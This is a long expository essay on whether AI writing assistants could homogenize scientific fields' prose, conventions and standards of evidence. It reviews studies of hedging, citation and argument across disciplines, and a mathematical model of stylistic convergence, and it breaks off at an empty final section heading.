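# Could AI writing assistance erode the distinct epistemic norms of scientific fields?

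## What it would mean for a field to lose its epistemic norms

Scientific fields differ in how firmly their members state results. A mathematician with a complete argument writes "we prove". A clinical researcher who has followed patients on a drug without assigning it at random writes that taking it "was associated with" fewer heart attacks. The wording differs because a valid proof guarantees that the theorem is true, whereas the patients who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with. Researchers in both fields now draft and edit with the same few AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so their phrasing may converge. That would not necessarily mean that their standards of evidence had converged too.

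An *epistemic norm* is a field's shared standard for what counts as good evidence and how strongly an author may state a claim based on it. The philosopher Wilholt's paper *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* defines research communities by such standards. Wilholt's examples include the convention that 0.05 is the highest reasonable significance level (roughly, the false-alarm rate a researcher tolerates in a statistical test), the toxicologists' rule that an animal experiment needs a control group to show that the set-up can detect an effect, and the biomedical rule that researchers register a clinical trial before starting it.

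Wilholt argues that such standards are partly conventional, because no method is simply the most reliable. Suppose a health service gave a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany. The test would produce about 240,000 false positives and be right 99.70% of the time. A sham test that was always negative would miss all 40,000 infected people and still be right 99.95% of the time. Nobody would choose the sham, so overall accuracy cannot settle which test is better. A community has to weigh false positives against false negatives, and the weights depend on how much harm each error does. Two fields with different thresholds may therefore both be right, and a common threshold could serve one of them badly. A field would lose a norm if its members stopped holding one another to it, so that papers breaking it passed review and drew no objection.

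A *writing convention* is a field's habitual way of hedging, citing or arranging an argument. It may or may not express an epistemic norm. The layout of a reference list probably has nothing to do with evidence, but avoiding the first person is harder to classify. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), a study of 240 articles from eight disciplines, quotes a biologist who found papers stronger without "we did this", since it should not matter who did the work. That reason comes close to a norm of replicability. Hyland ties such choices to each discipline's "permissible criteria of justification", but this link is an interpretation of word counts and interviews. We cannot tell from a count of pronouns alone whether writers are following a standard or a habit.

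A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". A *booster*, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates", raises it. Both belong to *metadiscourse*, wording that guides the reader or shows the writer's attitude rather than describing the subject itself. Hyland and Jiang explain in *Metadiscourse across languages and genres* that some linguists use the term only for remarks about the text, such as "in the next section". The broader sense also includes phrases such as "in my view", along with hedges and boosters.

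*Claim strength* is how firmly and how broadly a text asserts a result, regardless of the evidence for it. Hedges and boosters affect claim strength but do not fully determine it. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (Rudkin, 2026) invents a study of a social programme whose participants were not chosen at random. The study's report may say that exposure to the programme "is associated with" lower non-participation later on, but not that exposure "reduces" it. Adding "may" to the causal sentence would not fix the problem, because a hedge cannot supply evidence that the design lacks. Yet software that counted the word "may" would rate "may reduce" as the more cautious wording. Breadth can also change without any change in hedging, as when an editor cuts "in mice" from a title.

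### Where a model's default style comes from

Developers build a language model in stages, first training it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. This yields a base model, which continues any text it receives. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes a half-sentence about the American president in 2006, then continues with the sort of metadata common on web pages.

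*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that prediction already favors common phrases because they get the highest probability. That is true of a model that always picks the most likely word, but a base model that samples from its full probability distribution can reproduce much more of the variety in its training text. Most of the evidence points to the later stages of training as the source of the homogenization.

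In those stages, developers train the base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then train it on human preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how annotators compare answers and say which is more helpful or accurate. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

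*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) shows that the later training makes models' prose dense and noun-heavy. Six models received roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts and wrote the next 500. The base versions of Llama 3 used grammatical features at close to human rates. The versions with later training, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, were told to keep the style of the original, but they used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nouns built from verbs, such as "consumption", at one and a half to two times. All six models are well behind current ones.

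A slight preference among annotators may be enough to start such a shift. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had a base and a tuned version of a small Llama model continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned version used it 51.4 times. They then recruited people in countries like those where AI companies often hire annotators, and asked them to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words the tuned model overused and one with few. Participants preferred the version with many in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, though the experimenters had picked pairs that differed as much as possible in their use of these words. It is reasonable to infer, but not established, that training turned this small preference into the eighty-fold increase in "nuanced".

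Preferences are also only part of the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed an open model family, Olmo 3, through its training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One line of models, which had imitated worked answers from two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at the imitation stage and 4% in preference training. A line trained on broader examples lost 38% and then 23%. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, likewise found that short stories became more predictable to an unrelated model, with almost all of the change coming at the imitation stage. By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no significant change in stylistic divergence, but its estimates ranged from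 a 14% fall to a 1,194% rise and are too noisy to rule out much.

Different companies' models also have different defaults. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly", which are similar to hedges, more often than people do, while every version of Llama 3 used them less often. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found no em dashes in essays from a tuned Llama model, but about 14 per 1,000 words in essays from an OpenAI model. If researchers used several different models, opposite effects on their writing could partly cancel out.

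How much the model's defaults affect a paper depends on what the researcher asks for. In *drafting*, the model writes sentences from notes or results, and its defaults fill whatever the notes leave open. In *polishing*, the researcher asks the model to improve wording without asking it to check or change claims. *Revising* means reconsidering the argument, for instance after a new analysis or a referee's objection. Rudkin separates polishing from revising by whether the edit changes a claim. Changing "is associated with" to "reduces" alters the argument, even if the author wanted only smoother prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even models asked for minimal edits to essays raised the number of adjectives by 40 to 87%.

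### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of homogenization (a decline in the differences among texts, authors or fields) often conflate the claims that scientific fields are becoming more alike in their prose, in their conventions and in their standards of evidence. Sourati and colleagues similarly distinguish between diversity of language, perspective and reasoning in society at large.

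The claim about prose is the easiest to test. The test is to measure features such as vocabulary or sentence structure across many texts and show that they vary less than they used to, or less after editing than before. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, summarises such a study of more than 880,000 texts, including academic papers. When three older models rewrote thousands of human texts, variation in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. In 87% of cases, the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. Prose can evidently converge while most of the content stays the same. The similarity score is a coarse measure for scientific claims, though, since replacing "is associated with" with "reduces" in a long passage would probably barely change it.

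To support the claim about conventions, a study would have to show that fields' averages have moved toward each other on habits that distinguish them, such as hedging rates or citation density. It would also need the trend from before language models, because conventions were already drifting. Hyland and Jiang describe a considerable increase over fifty years in how much research writers orient their text to the reader. The study would also need a way to separate papers written with AI help from papers written without it.

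Showing that a field's standards have eroded requires evidence about what the field accepts, such as whether referees still reject experiments without controls or causal conclusions drawn from observational data. Word counts cannot establish this. An investigator could send the same flawed manuscript to referees in several fields, repeat the study some years later, and see whether the verdicts had become more similar across fields. But a baseline is mostly missing. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter defends the norm that authors should believe what they publish, partly because it leads them to match the strength of a claim to the evidence. Buckwalter notes that nobody has systematically investigated whether the various fields accept even this general norm.

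Any of the three can be true without the others. A strict copy editor can make a journal's articles sound alike while its referees keep the same demands. Two fields could adopt the same significance threshold, perhaps for good reasons, and still write as differently as before.

### Variation within fields and between them

Even a large fall in overall variety would not show that fields had come together. Papers inside one field differ among themselves (within-field difference), and the averages of different fields lie apart (between-field difference). If one measures variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, the two parts add up exactly:

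total variance = average variance within fields + variance of the field averages

In an invented example, two fields have equal numbers of papers. Papers in field A average 16 hedges per 1,000 words, and papers in field B average 4. The standard deviation in each field, roughly the typical distance of a paper from its field's average, is 3, so the variance within fields is 3² = 9. The overall average is 10, and each field's average is 6 away from it, so the variance between fields is 6² = 36. The total variance is 45. AI editing could act on these papers in several ways.

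| | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Ratio | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 to 1 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Every text moves halfway to 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 to 1 | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Every text loses a quarter of its hedges | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4 to 1 | 5.06 | 20.25 | 25.31 |
| The spread inside each field halves | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 to 1 | 2.25 | 36 | 38.25 |

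Total variance falls in every case, so a reader could not distinguish these cases from the total alone. Only the move toward 8 makes the fields converge, because authors in A hedge less, authors in B hedge more, and the gap halves. When editing removes a quarter of all hedges, the gap shrinks from 12 to 9 only because everyone hedges less, and A still hedges four times as much as B. That could be a serious loss of caution in both fields without making their relative habits any more alike. When editing only narrows the spread within each field, the averages stay the same, and a reader could tell the two fields apart more easily than before.

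Testing whether software can still guess a paper's field from its hedging can miss convergence, because the software's success depends on the gap between the fields' average hedging rates relative to the spread within each field. Before editing, the gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 3, a ratio of 4. After every text has moved halfway to 8, the gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the ratio is still 4. Software fitted to the edited papers would do exactly as well as before. A study of convergence therefore has to include the averages themselves.

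The invented gap of 12 hedges per 1,000 words is about as large as the widest gap Hyland found among eight disciplines, between mechanical engineering (8.2) and marketing (20.0). Sociology and microbiology differed by only about one hedge per 1,000 words, and even halving a gap that small would be hard to detect.

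## How fields differ in hedging, citation and argument

Hyland calculated these rates from 1.4 million words of text, with 30 articles from each discipline. A program searched the texts for 320 words and phrases, and Hyland checked in context that each one expressed the writer's attitude or addressed the reader. The table shows hedges and boosters per 1,000 words and the ratio of hedges to boosters.

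| Field | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Microbiology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Electrical engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Linguists often call the humanities and social sciences "soft" fields and the natural sciences and engineering "hard" ones. Per 1,000 words, the four soft fields together used about 1.7 times as many hedges as the four hard ones, but also about 1.6 times as many boosters. Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, attributes both differences to what readers already accept. Engineers can assume that their readers know the methods and can judge whether the authors applied them properly. Sociologists control fewer variables, and their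 readers may doubt the method itself. Sociologists therefore need hedges to leave room for rival interpretations and boosters to argue against them.

The fields rank differently in the last column. Philosophers hedge more often than microbiologists, but they use boosters so much more often that they have only about half as many hedges per booster. Either field can therefore count as the more cautious, depending on the measure.

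Some of the researchers Hyland interviewed gave reasons for their wording that had little to do with evidence. A sociologist wanted to sound committed "even when I'm uncertain". Another thought that people who write "suggest" stay unknown, while those who take extreme positions become known. A biologist said that colleagues discourage firm claims because journals may reject papers that make them. These are only a few remarks, but they suggest that some authors hedge to suit readers and referees as well as to reflect their results.

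### How fields cite

An *integral* citation makes the source part of the sentence, as in "Durkheim argued that", while a *non-integral* citation puts it in brackets or a numbered note. *Academic attribution* (Hyland, 1999) compared the two in 80 articles from eight disciplines. Physicists and engineers mostly used non-integral citations, whereas philosophers and sociologists more often named the author in the sentence. To introduce sources, writers in soft fields favored the verbs "argue" and "suggest", and those in hard fields favored "report", "describe" and "show". "Say" and "think" appeared almost only in philosophy, while electronics papers contained 70% of the instances of "use".

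The verb used to cite a claim affects how strong the claim sounds. A writer who uses "Smith argues" presents a position that the reader may reject, while one who uses "Smith shows" presents the result as established. An editor who swapped these verbs for variety would change the author's stated judgment of Smith's evidence.

Citation habits have also changed a great deal. In *Points of reference*, Hyland and Jiang (2019) sampled 360 articles from the same journals in 1965, 1985 and 2015. Their figures give these totals per 1,000 words:

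| Field | 1965 | 1985 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11.7 | 13.1 | 17.1 |
| Sociology | 5.9 | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| Applied linguistics | 0.4 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Electrical engineering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |

In 1965, biologists cited about 27 times as often as applied linguists. By 2015, the highest rate among the four fields was only 1.7 times the lowest, and the gap between the two had shrunk from 11.3 citations per 1,000 words to 6.8. The rates converged years before ChatGPT was released, probably because applied linguistics had hardly any literature to cite in 1965 and online search later made sources easier to find in every field. Biology's lead is partly due to the sample, which includes two review journals. The convergence in citation rates does not establish that applied linguists had adopted biologists' standards of evidence.

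Over the same period, the share of citations with a reporting verb fell from 31% to 12%. Authors increasingly cited sources without indicating what they thought of them. Some differences between fields remained large. In 2015, sociologists and applied linguists quoted their source directly in about one citation in eight, but the engineering articles contained no quotations. That difference probably reflects the kind of evidence involved, since a sociologist may be analysing a theorist's exact words, whereas an engineer usually needs only the result.

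### How a paper makes its case

In *Genre Analysis* (1990), the linguist John Swales gave the best-known account of how article introductions persuade, drawing on 48 articles from the natural and social sciences. He divided an introduction into three *moves*, passages that each serve one purpose. Writers first establish a territory by saying that the topic matters and reviewing earlier findings. They then establish a niche by pointing out a gap, raising a question or disputing an earlier claim. Finally, they occupy the niche by announcing what they did or found. For example, an introduction might say that poor sleep is common among nurses, that earlier studies relied on nurses' own reports, and that the new study measured sleep with wrist sensors.

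The model describes how authors justify doing the work but not what would make the result believable, and fields differ more on the latter. A mathematics paper states definitions and a theorem, then derives the theorem step by step. The reader can in principle check every step, so the proof itself is the evidence. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra, in *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, counted expressions of certainty and attitude in 1.6 million words of articles published between 2016 and 2020 in eight disciplines. Clauses such as "we prove that" and "this shows that", in which a verb of certainty introduces a claim, appeared 3.1 times per 1,000 words in mathematics and 0.8 times in history.

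In laboratory science, readers cannot check the result from the page alone. Researchers describe a procedure that others could repeat, report what happened and then interpret it, usually in separate sections. *Comparative Analysis of Metadiscourse Markers in Moves of the Discussion Section* (Jin and Tongpoon Patanasorn, 2026) divides 200 Discussion sections into moves, such as reporting results or drawing implications, and counts metadiscourse in each. When reporting results in English, physicists and engineers pointed to other parts of their own paper, such as figures and tables, 6.1 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.7 times for researchers in education and linguistics. In Chinese articles, the rates were 6.8 and 1.3. When drawing implications in English, researchers in education and linguistics used more than twice as many expressions of attitude, such as "important" or "surprising",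 as physicists and engineers did.

Historians cannot rerun the events they study, so they argue from surviving sources and have to show that their account explains those sources better than rival accounts do. Adverbs of likelihood such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared 0.77 times per 1,000 words in Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's history articles, and at most 0.28 times in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. One of the history articles said that inoculation "probably accounted for" much of the lower mortality of wealthy families in the late eighteenth century, a claim that no experiment can now test.

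Philosophers share few data with their readers, so they have to take them through the reasoning. This may be why Hyland found 11.0 references to the reader per 1,000 words in philosophy, mostly an inclusive "we", and only 0.1 in microbiology. The fields Hyland studied differed much less in hedging, by at most about 2.4 to 1, compared with 110 to 1 for these references to the reader.

### Standards behind the prose

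Hyland and Swales started from texts, whereas the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years watching scientists work. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physics experiments at CERN with molecular biology laboratories in Germany.

Particle physicists cannot inspect the particles they study. Most of the signals their detectors record come from uninteresting collisions or from the equipment itself, so a raw count means very little. Physicists therefore put much of their effort into learning what could mislead them. They simulate the background, work out how many real events the detector misses and estimate how far each flaw in the apparatus could shift the result. Knorr Cetina calls this knowledge of the limits and errors of one's own methods "negative knowledge".

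Unlike the physicists, the molecular biologists handled their material directly and seldom stopped to establish why a procedure had failed. They varied it until something worked, then built further experiments on what had worked. Hundreds of physicists shared responsibility for a result and criticized one another's analyses before outsiders saw them, whereas a biologist usually had their own project within a small laboratory.

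The same behavior can thus be good practice in one field and misconduct in the other. A biologist who adjusts the conditions until a gene-copying reaction works has solved a technical problem, but a physicist who adjusts the selection of events until a signal appears may have created that signal out of noise. Knorr Cetina did this fieldwork decades ago, and much of biology now involves large consortia and heavy statistics, so the contrast is probably less sharp today.

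Particle physicists express much of their doubt in numbers, as error estimates attached to each result. They also reserve the phrase "evidence for" a new particle for a signal at least three standard deviations above background, and "observation of" for one at least five above, which background alone would produce about once in 3.5 million experiments. The choice of phrase therefore matches the field's standard of evidence almost perfectly. Counts of hedges would miss most of this. The usual lists of hedges and boosters include neither "evidence" nor "observation", and a copy editor could easily take them for synonyms.

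### Two newer tests

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, rather than word counts to measure how strong papers' claims sound. The model rated up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings were lowest in the humanities and social sciences and highest in the formal sciences. The model flagged hedges in nearly all articles, except in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal, where it flagged them less often.

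The ranking fits the idea that claim strength depends on the available evidence, but Thelwall acknowledges that the model may have used a paper's topic as a cue. If it had learned to associate mathematics with certainty and sociology with uncertainty, its ratings would partly reflect each field's reputation. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human judgments because the aim was to learn how language models interpret papers. One could test for this effect by masking the technical terms and having the model rate the papers again.

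A second result is less open to this objection because it compares sections of the same paper. According to the model, authors in six of the eight journals stated their main result less strongly in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, the wording was about equally strong in each section. The evidence for a result is the same throughout a paper, so something else must explain the stronger wording. Abstracts are short and have to attract readers, so authors have less room for qualifications and more reason to drop them. All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and in most of them fewer than half of the articles had the sections needed for this comparison.

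Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra tested whether a statistical model could tell hard from soft fields by nine features of wording, including hedges, boosters, modal verbs and first-person references. The final model dropped those four and kept adverbs such as "probably", attitude markers, and three types of clause, including the type in "it is clear that". Given one article from a hard field and one from a soft field, it would correctly identify the soft one about 93% of the time. When the researchers grouped the eight disciplines by the same five features, the two resulting clusters exactly matched the division into hard and soft.

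Hedging may still differ between fields. "Probably", "perhaps" and "possibly" were on the lists of both adverbs and hedges, so the hedge count may have added little once the model had the adverbs. The clean clusters are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had chosen those five features for their ability to separate the same articles. New articles would make a stronger test. The paper calls stance features "perfect proxies" for identifying disciplines, but it showed only that they separate two broad families.

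Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra also found more self-reference in the hard fields, above all in mathematics, where writers use "we" to lead the reader through a calculation. This contradicts Hyland's well-known finding that scientists and engineers refer to themselves less than writers in soft fields do. Hyland's sample contained no mathematics, so whether "the sciences" avoid the first person depends on which sciences one counts.

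### Hedging was falling before ChatGPT

Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, compared 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020, with 20 for each field and year. Both researchers checked the words in context, which removed cases such as "could" meaning "was able to". Hedges became rarer in all four fields:

| Field | 1960 to 1990 | 1990 to 2020 | 1960 to 2020 |
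|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −13% | −30% | −39% |
| History | −14% | −26% | −37% |
| Mechanical engineering | −33% | −8% | −38% |
| Physics | −34% | −10% | −40% |

Boosters also declined in all four fields, but the decline was statistically significant only in education and history. In mechanical engineering and physics it was under 7% over the sixty years, which could be due to chance.

Yang and Guo conclude that the boundary between hard and soft fields has blurred. For hedging, this depends on the starting date. Measured from 1990, education and history moved quickly toward the hard fields, but measured from 1960, all four fields lost a similar share of their hedges, so the relative differences between them hardly changed. The results differ because hedging declined earlier in the hard fields. A study of AI's effect after 2022 therefore needs a separate baseline for each field.

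The evidence for a decline in hedging is mixed. According to Yang and Guo's review, Hyland and Jiang compared articles from 1965 to 2015 and found that hedges fell in applied linguistics and sociology but rose in biology and electrical engineering. A study of biochemistry from 1972 to 2017 found fewer hedges and more boosters. The studies used different journals and word lists, and 20 articles is a small sample for a discipline. Yang and Guo's significance test also treats each word as an independent observation, but hedges cluster in particular articles and authors, so the test overstates how certain the changes are.

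A larger study found a similar trend in one journal. According to Thelwall, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a program to count hedges in 2,652 articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Hedging declined, and they linked this to an increasingly promotional style. Yang and Guo similarly suggest that authors sound more certain to improve their chances of publication, but they interviewed no authors or editors.

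Hedging may have declined for less troubling reasons. Better instruments and larger samples may have given researchers firmer results, letting them hedge less without lowering their standards. Researchers may also have begun to express more of their uncertainty through confidence intervals and error bars instead of words. Articles also became much longer in all four fields Yang and Guo studied. If the extra pages mostly describe methods and data, which need little hedging, the number of hedges per 10,000 words would fall even if authors qualified their conclusions as carefully as before. Counting hedges can't distinguish these explanations from a real loss of caution.

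### When a convention expresses a standard

A convention that expresses an epistemic norm should change with the evidence, but not with the language, journal or audience alone. Few studies have tested this directly. The closest one cited by Yang and Guo, Hu and Cao (2015), compared articles in applied linguistics, education and psychology and found that hedging and boosting differed by research paradigm as well as by discipline. This suggests that a field's average level of hedging and boosting partly reflects its mix of methods. If psychologists ran more experiments and fewer interview studies, their average could shift even if they wrote up each kind of study as before.

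Several of the differences described above do seem to reflect the kind of evidence each field has, as with the mathematicians' "we prove". Historians write "probably" about causes they can only infer. Physicists and engineers point to their figures in Chinese as well as in English, so that habit probably doesn't come from English writing conventions. The particle physicists' distinction between "evidence" and "observation" is the clearest case, because the field has assigned a statistical threshold to each word.

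First-person reference is a less reliable sign of a field's epistemic norms because it also varies with language. Jin and Tongpoon Patanasorn found that authors in both hard and soft fields referred to themselves significantly more in English than in Chinese, although physicists presumably need the same evidence in either language. The overall rate of hedging is also a doubtful sign. Thelwall cites a study by Mur-Dueñas that found more hedges in English than in Spanish articles on business management. A difference in politeness or rhetorical tradition seems at least as likely to explain this as a difference in the kinds of research the two groups of journals publish.

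Other habits look like etiquette or house style. An electrical engineer told Hyland that questions to the reader would seem irrelevant and probably condescending, while a philosopher said that philosophy consists of questions. Engineers told Hyland they use commands such as "consider" partly to save space. Citation form may also depend on the journal. Numbered references in square brackets make it natural to leave authors' names out of the sentence, whatever the writer believes about the impersonality of science.

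A convention can also serve a norm in some uses and promotion in others. Writers use "significantly" to report the result of a statistical test, but also to make a finding sound important. Yang and Guo counted the word as a booster and found that it became almost four times as common in physics between 1960 and 2020. Their examples of boosters include "significantly higher" test scores in an education article, where the word may well have had its statistical meaning.

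Such ambiguities are a general weakness of word counts, and they do not cancel out between fields, because each field has its own technical uses of ordinary words. In mathematics, "suppose" usually introduces an assumption for a proof and expresses no doubt. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra nevertheless counted it among verbs of likelihood, and "suppose" and "assume" as instructions to the reader made up more than half of such clauses in their hard fields. They also counted "twice as likely to" as an expression of the author's stance, which raised the total for political science, though the phrase often reports a ratio. Yang and Guo counted "highest" as a booster in a sentence about the highest recorded temperature at which an element superconducts, but the word reports a measurement there, and hedging it would make the sentence less accurate.

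More basically, a hedging rate does not show which claims the author hedged. A paper with 15 hedges per 1,000 words may have them all in background remarks and state an unsupported conclusion without qualification. Another may have very few because its authors claimed only what they could support. Hyland notes that writers sometimes leave an obvious conclusion undrawn, and that colleagues notice the omission. This can be the most cautious choice available, but it does not raise the hedging rate.

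## Why shared wording might change standards, and why it might not

Hedging rates are a poor measure of what a field accepts as evidence, so AI editing could change them without changing the field's standards. The argument that standards would change too starts from language models' tendency to produce common patterns. Many authors use the same few models, so their papers move toward those patterns. Readers and newcomers to the field learn to write from the edited papers, and developers train new models on them. Eventually, on this argument, authors' reasoning changes to match their writing.

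Sourati and colleagues published the fullest version of this argument in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, though it concerns society in general rather than science. They argue that people absorb a model's phrasing and framing of a subject, then produce text that shapes the next model. Over time, this could alter what people regard as credible or as good reasoning. Retraining would speed this up, but the argument could work without it. The other four steps are all necessary, so if each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance of holding.

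### From models to papers

The tendency toward common patterns that Sourati and colleagues describe would make writing in different fields more alike only if models used the same patterns in every field. But a model's word choice depends on context, and mathematics papers commonly state a result with "we prove". A model that followed each field's common patterns would make papers within a field more alike but leave the differences between fields unchanged. We could reject the claim that this tendency makes fields more alike if model-written papers differed between fields about as much as human-written ones in how they hedge, cite and argue.

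How strongly AI assistance pulls authors toward one style depends on how many models they use. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that millions of people used a single model, GPT-3.5, in the 18 months or so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The pull would be weaker if researchers now used a range of models with different defaults, or gave them such different instructions that the edits had little in common.

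### From papers to readers

People pick up words from chatbots. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

The researchers also studied unscripted podcasts. They estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by tracking words it does not favor. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" also became more common in machine learning conference talks. This is weaker evidence that speakers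 had absorbed the words, because a model may have helped write their notes.

However, choosing "mug" over "cup" has nothing to do with evidence. A more relevant experiment would give new doctoral students either edited or unedited papers from their field, then ask them to write up a weak result. If both groups were equally cautious in stating it, that would count against this step. Students also learn from supervisors, referees and older papers, which may counteract what they pick up from edited ones.

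Authors may also avoid a model's style once they recognize it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in abstracts after researchers identified them in spring 2024 as signs of AI use. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" eventually fell to 15% below its expected level, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. Changes in the models may explain part of the decline, since GPT-5 uses "delve" much less than its predecessors did. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a similar shift in favored words in engineering abstracts, but could not separate changes in the tools from changes in how authors use them.

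Avoiding a few words known as signs of AI writing would do little to protect epistemic norms. An author can tell a model not to use "delve", or replace it afterwards. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that it is harder to put back words that models tend to leave out. A missing "probably" is also much harder to notice than an odd verb, so authors seem least likely to correct the edits that most affect how strong a claim is.

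### A mathematical model of convergence

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out what repeated use of AI would do to a population of authors. Their theory covers style only, not reasoning. They represent a style as a probability distribution over features such as word choices and sentence structures. An author has a current style *p* and a preferred style *r*, and the language model has a style *q*. At each step, the author moves part of the way toward a compromise between *r* and *q*:

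new *p* = (1 − α)*p* + α[(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*]

Here α is the speed at which the author adapts, and λ, the author's *conformity*, is the weight of the model's style in the compromise. Both lie between 0 and 1. If developers retrain the model on what authors write, its style changes too:

new *q* = β*q* + (1 − β) × (average of the authors' new styles)

The parameter β is the weight on the model's old style. With a fixed model, each author's style eventually settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*. The speed α affects how soon it settles but not where. If all authors have the same λ, the differences between their styles shrink to a fraction 1 − λ of the differences between their preferred styles. They vanish only if λ is 1, which means authors give their own preferences no weight.

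Thejaswi and colleagues also consider personalized models, which learn partly from their own user and partly from everyone. If ρ is the share of new material that comes from the user, the final differences are (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the original ones.

The table applies this to the two invented fields from earlier, which use 16 and 4 hedges per 1,000 words. It treats each field as a single author with a conformity of one half, and the model starts at 8 hedges per 1,000 words.

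| | Field A | Field B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred style | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Shared model, never retrained | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared model, retrained on both fields | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Personalized models, ρ = 2/3 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Personalized models, ρ = 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Retraining moves the shared model from 8 hedges to 10 but leaves the gap between the fields at 6, even though Sourati and colleagues expect such feedback to reinforce homogenization. The gap stays the same only if everyone conforms equally. When Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 authors with different levels of conformity, retraining a shared model reduced diversity further. Fully personalized models preserved nearly all of it, with the diversity measure falling from about 0.175 to 0.171. It ended at 0.057 when the personalized models learned only from the whole population. The simulations used made-up parameters,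 so they illustrate the theory and are not forecasts.

The most doubtful assumption is that preferred styles never change. If newcomers learned their preferences from edited papers, the next generation would start with a gap of 6 instead of 12. With a shared model fixed at 8, the gap would then fall to 3, and to 1.5 a generation later. Long-run diversity therefore depends on how newcomers form their preferences, which the theory leaves out. The theory also omits the influence of collaborators, reviewers and disciplinary norms, as its authors acknowledge.

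In a second part, authors choose how much to conform. They gain from writing in the model's style, perhaps because reviewers find it clearer (*b*), but dislike giving up their own style (*c*) and value being distinguishable from others (θ). When *b* is greater than θ, each author chooses a conformity of (*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*). If all authors value distinctiveness equally, the best level for the group is (*b* − 2θ)/(*b* − 2θ + *c*), or zero if *b* is no more than 2θ. For *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, authors choose two-thirds, but one-half would be best for the group. They conform too much because they ignore what others lose when there is less contrast between styles. If nobody values distinctiveness (θ = 0), the two levels are equal and convergence is simply useful standardization.

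This result assumes that authors differ from the model in unrelated ways, which fits scientific fields poorly. Two philosophers, for example, may both hedge more than the model does. If the one closer to the model conforms further, the other becomes more distinctive. Thejaswi and colleagues show that such similarities can reverse the effect, so authors within a field will not necessarily conform too much.

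### From writing to reasoning

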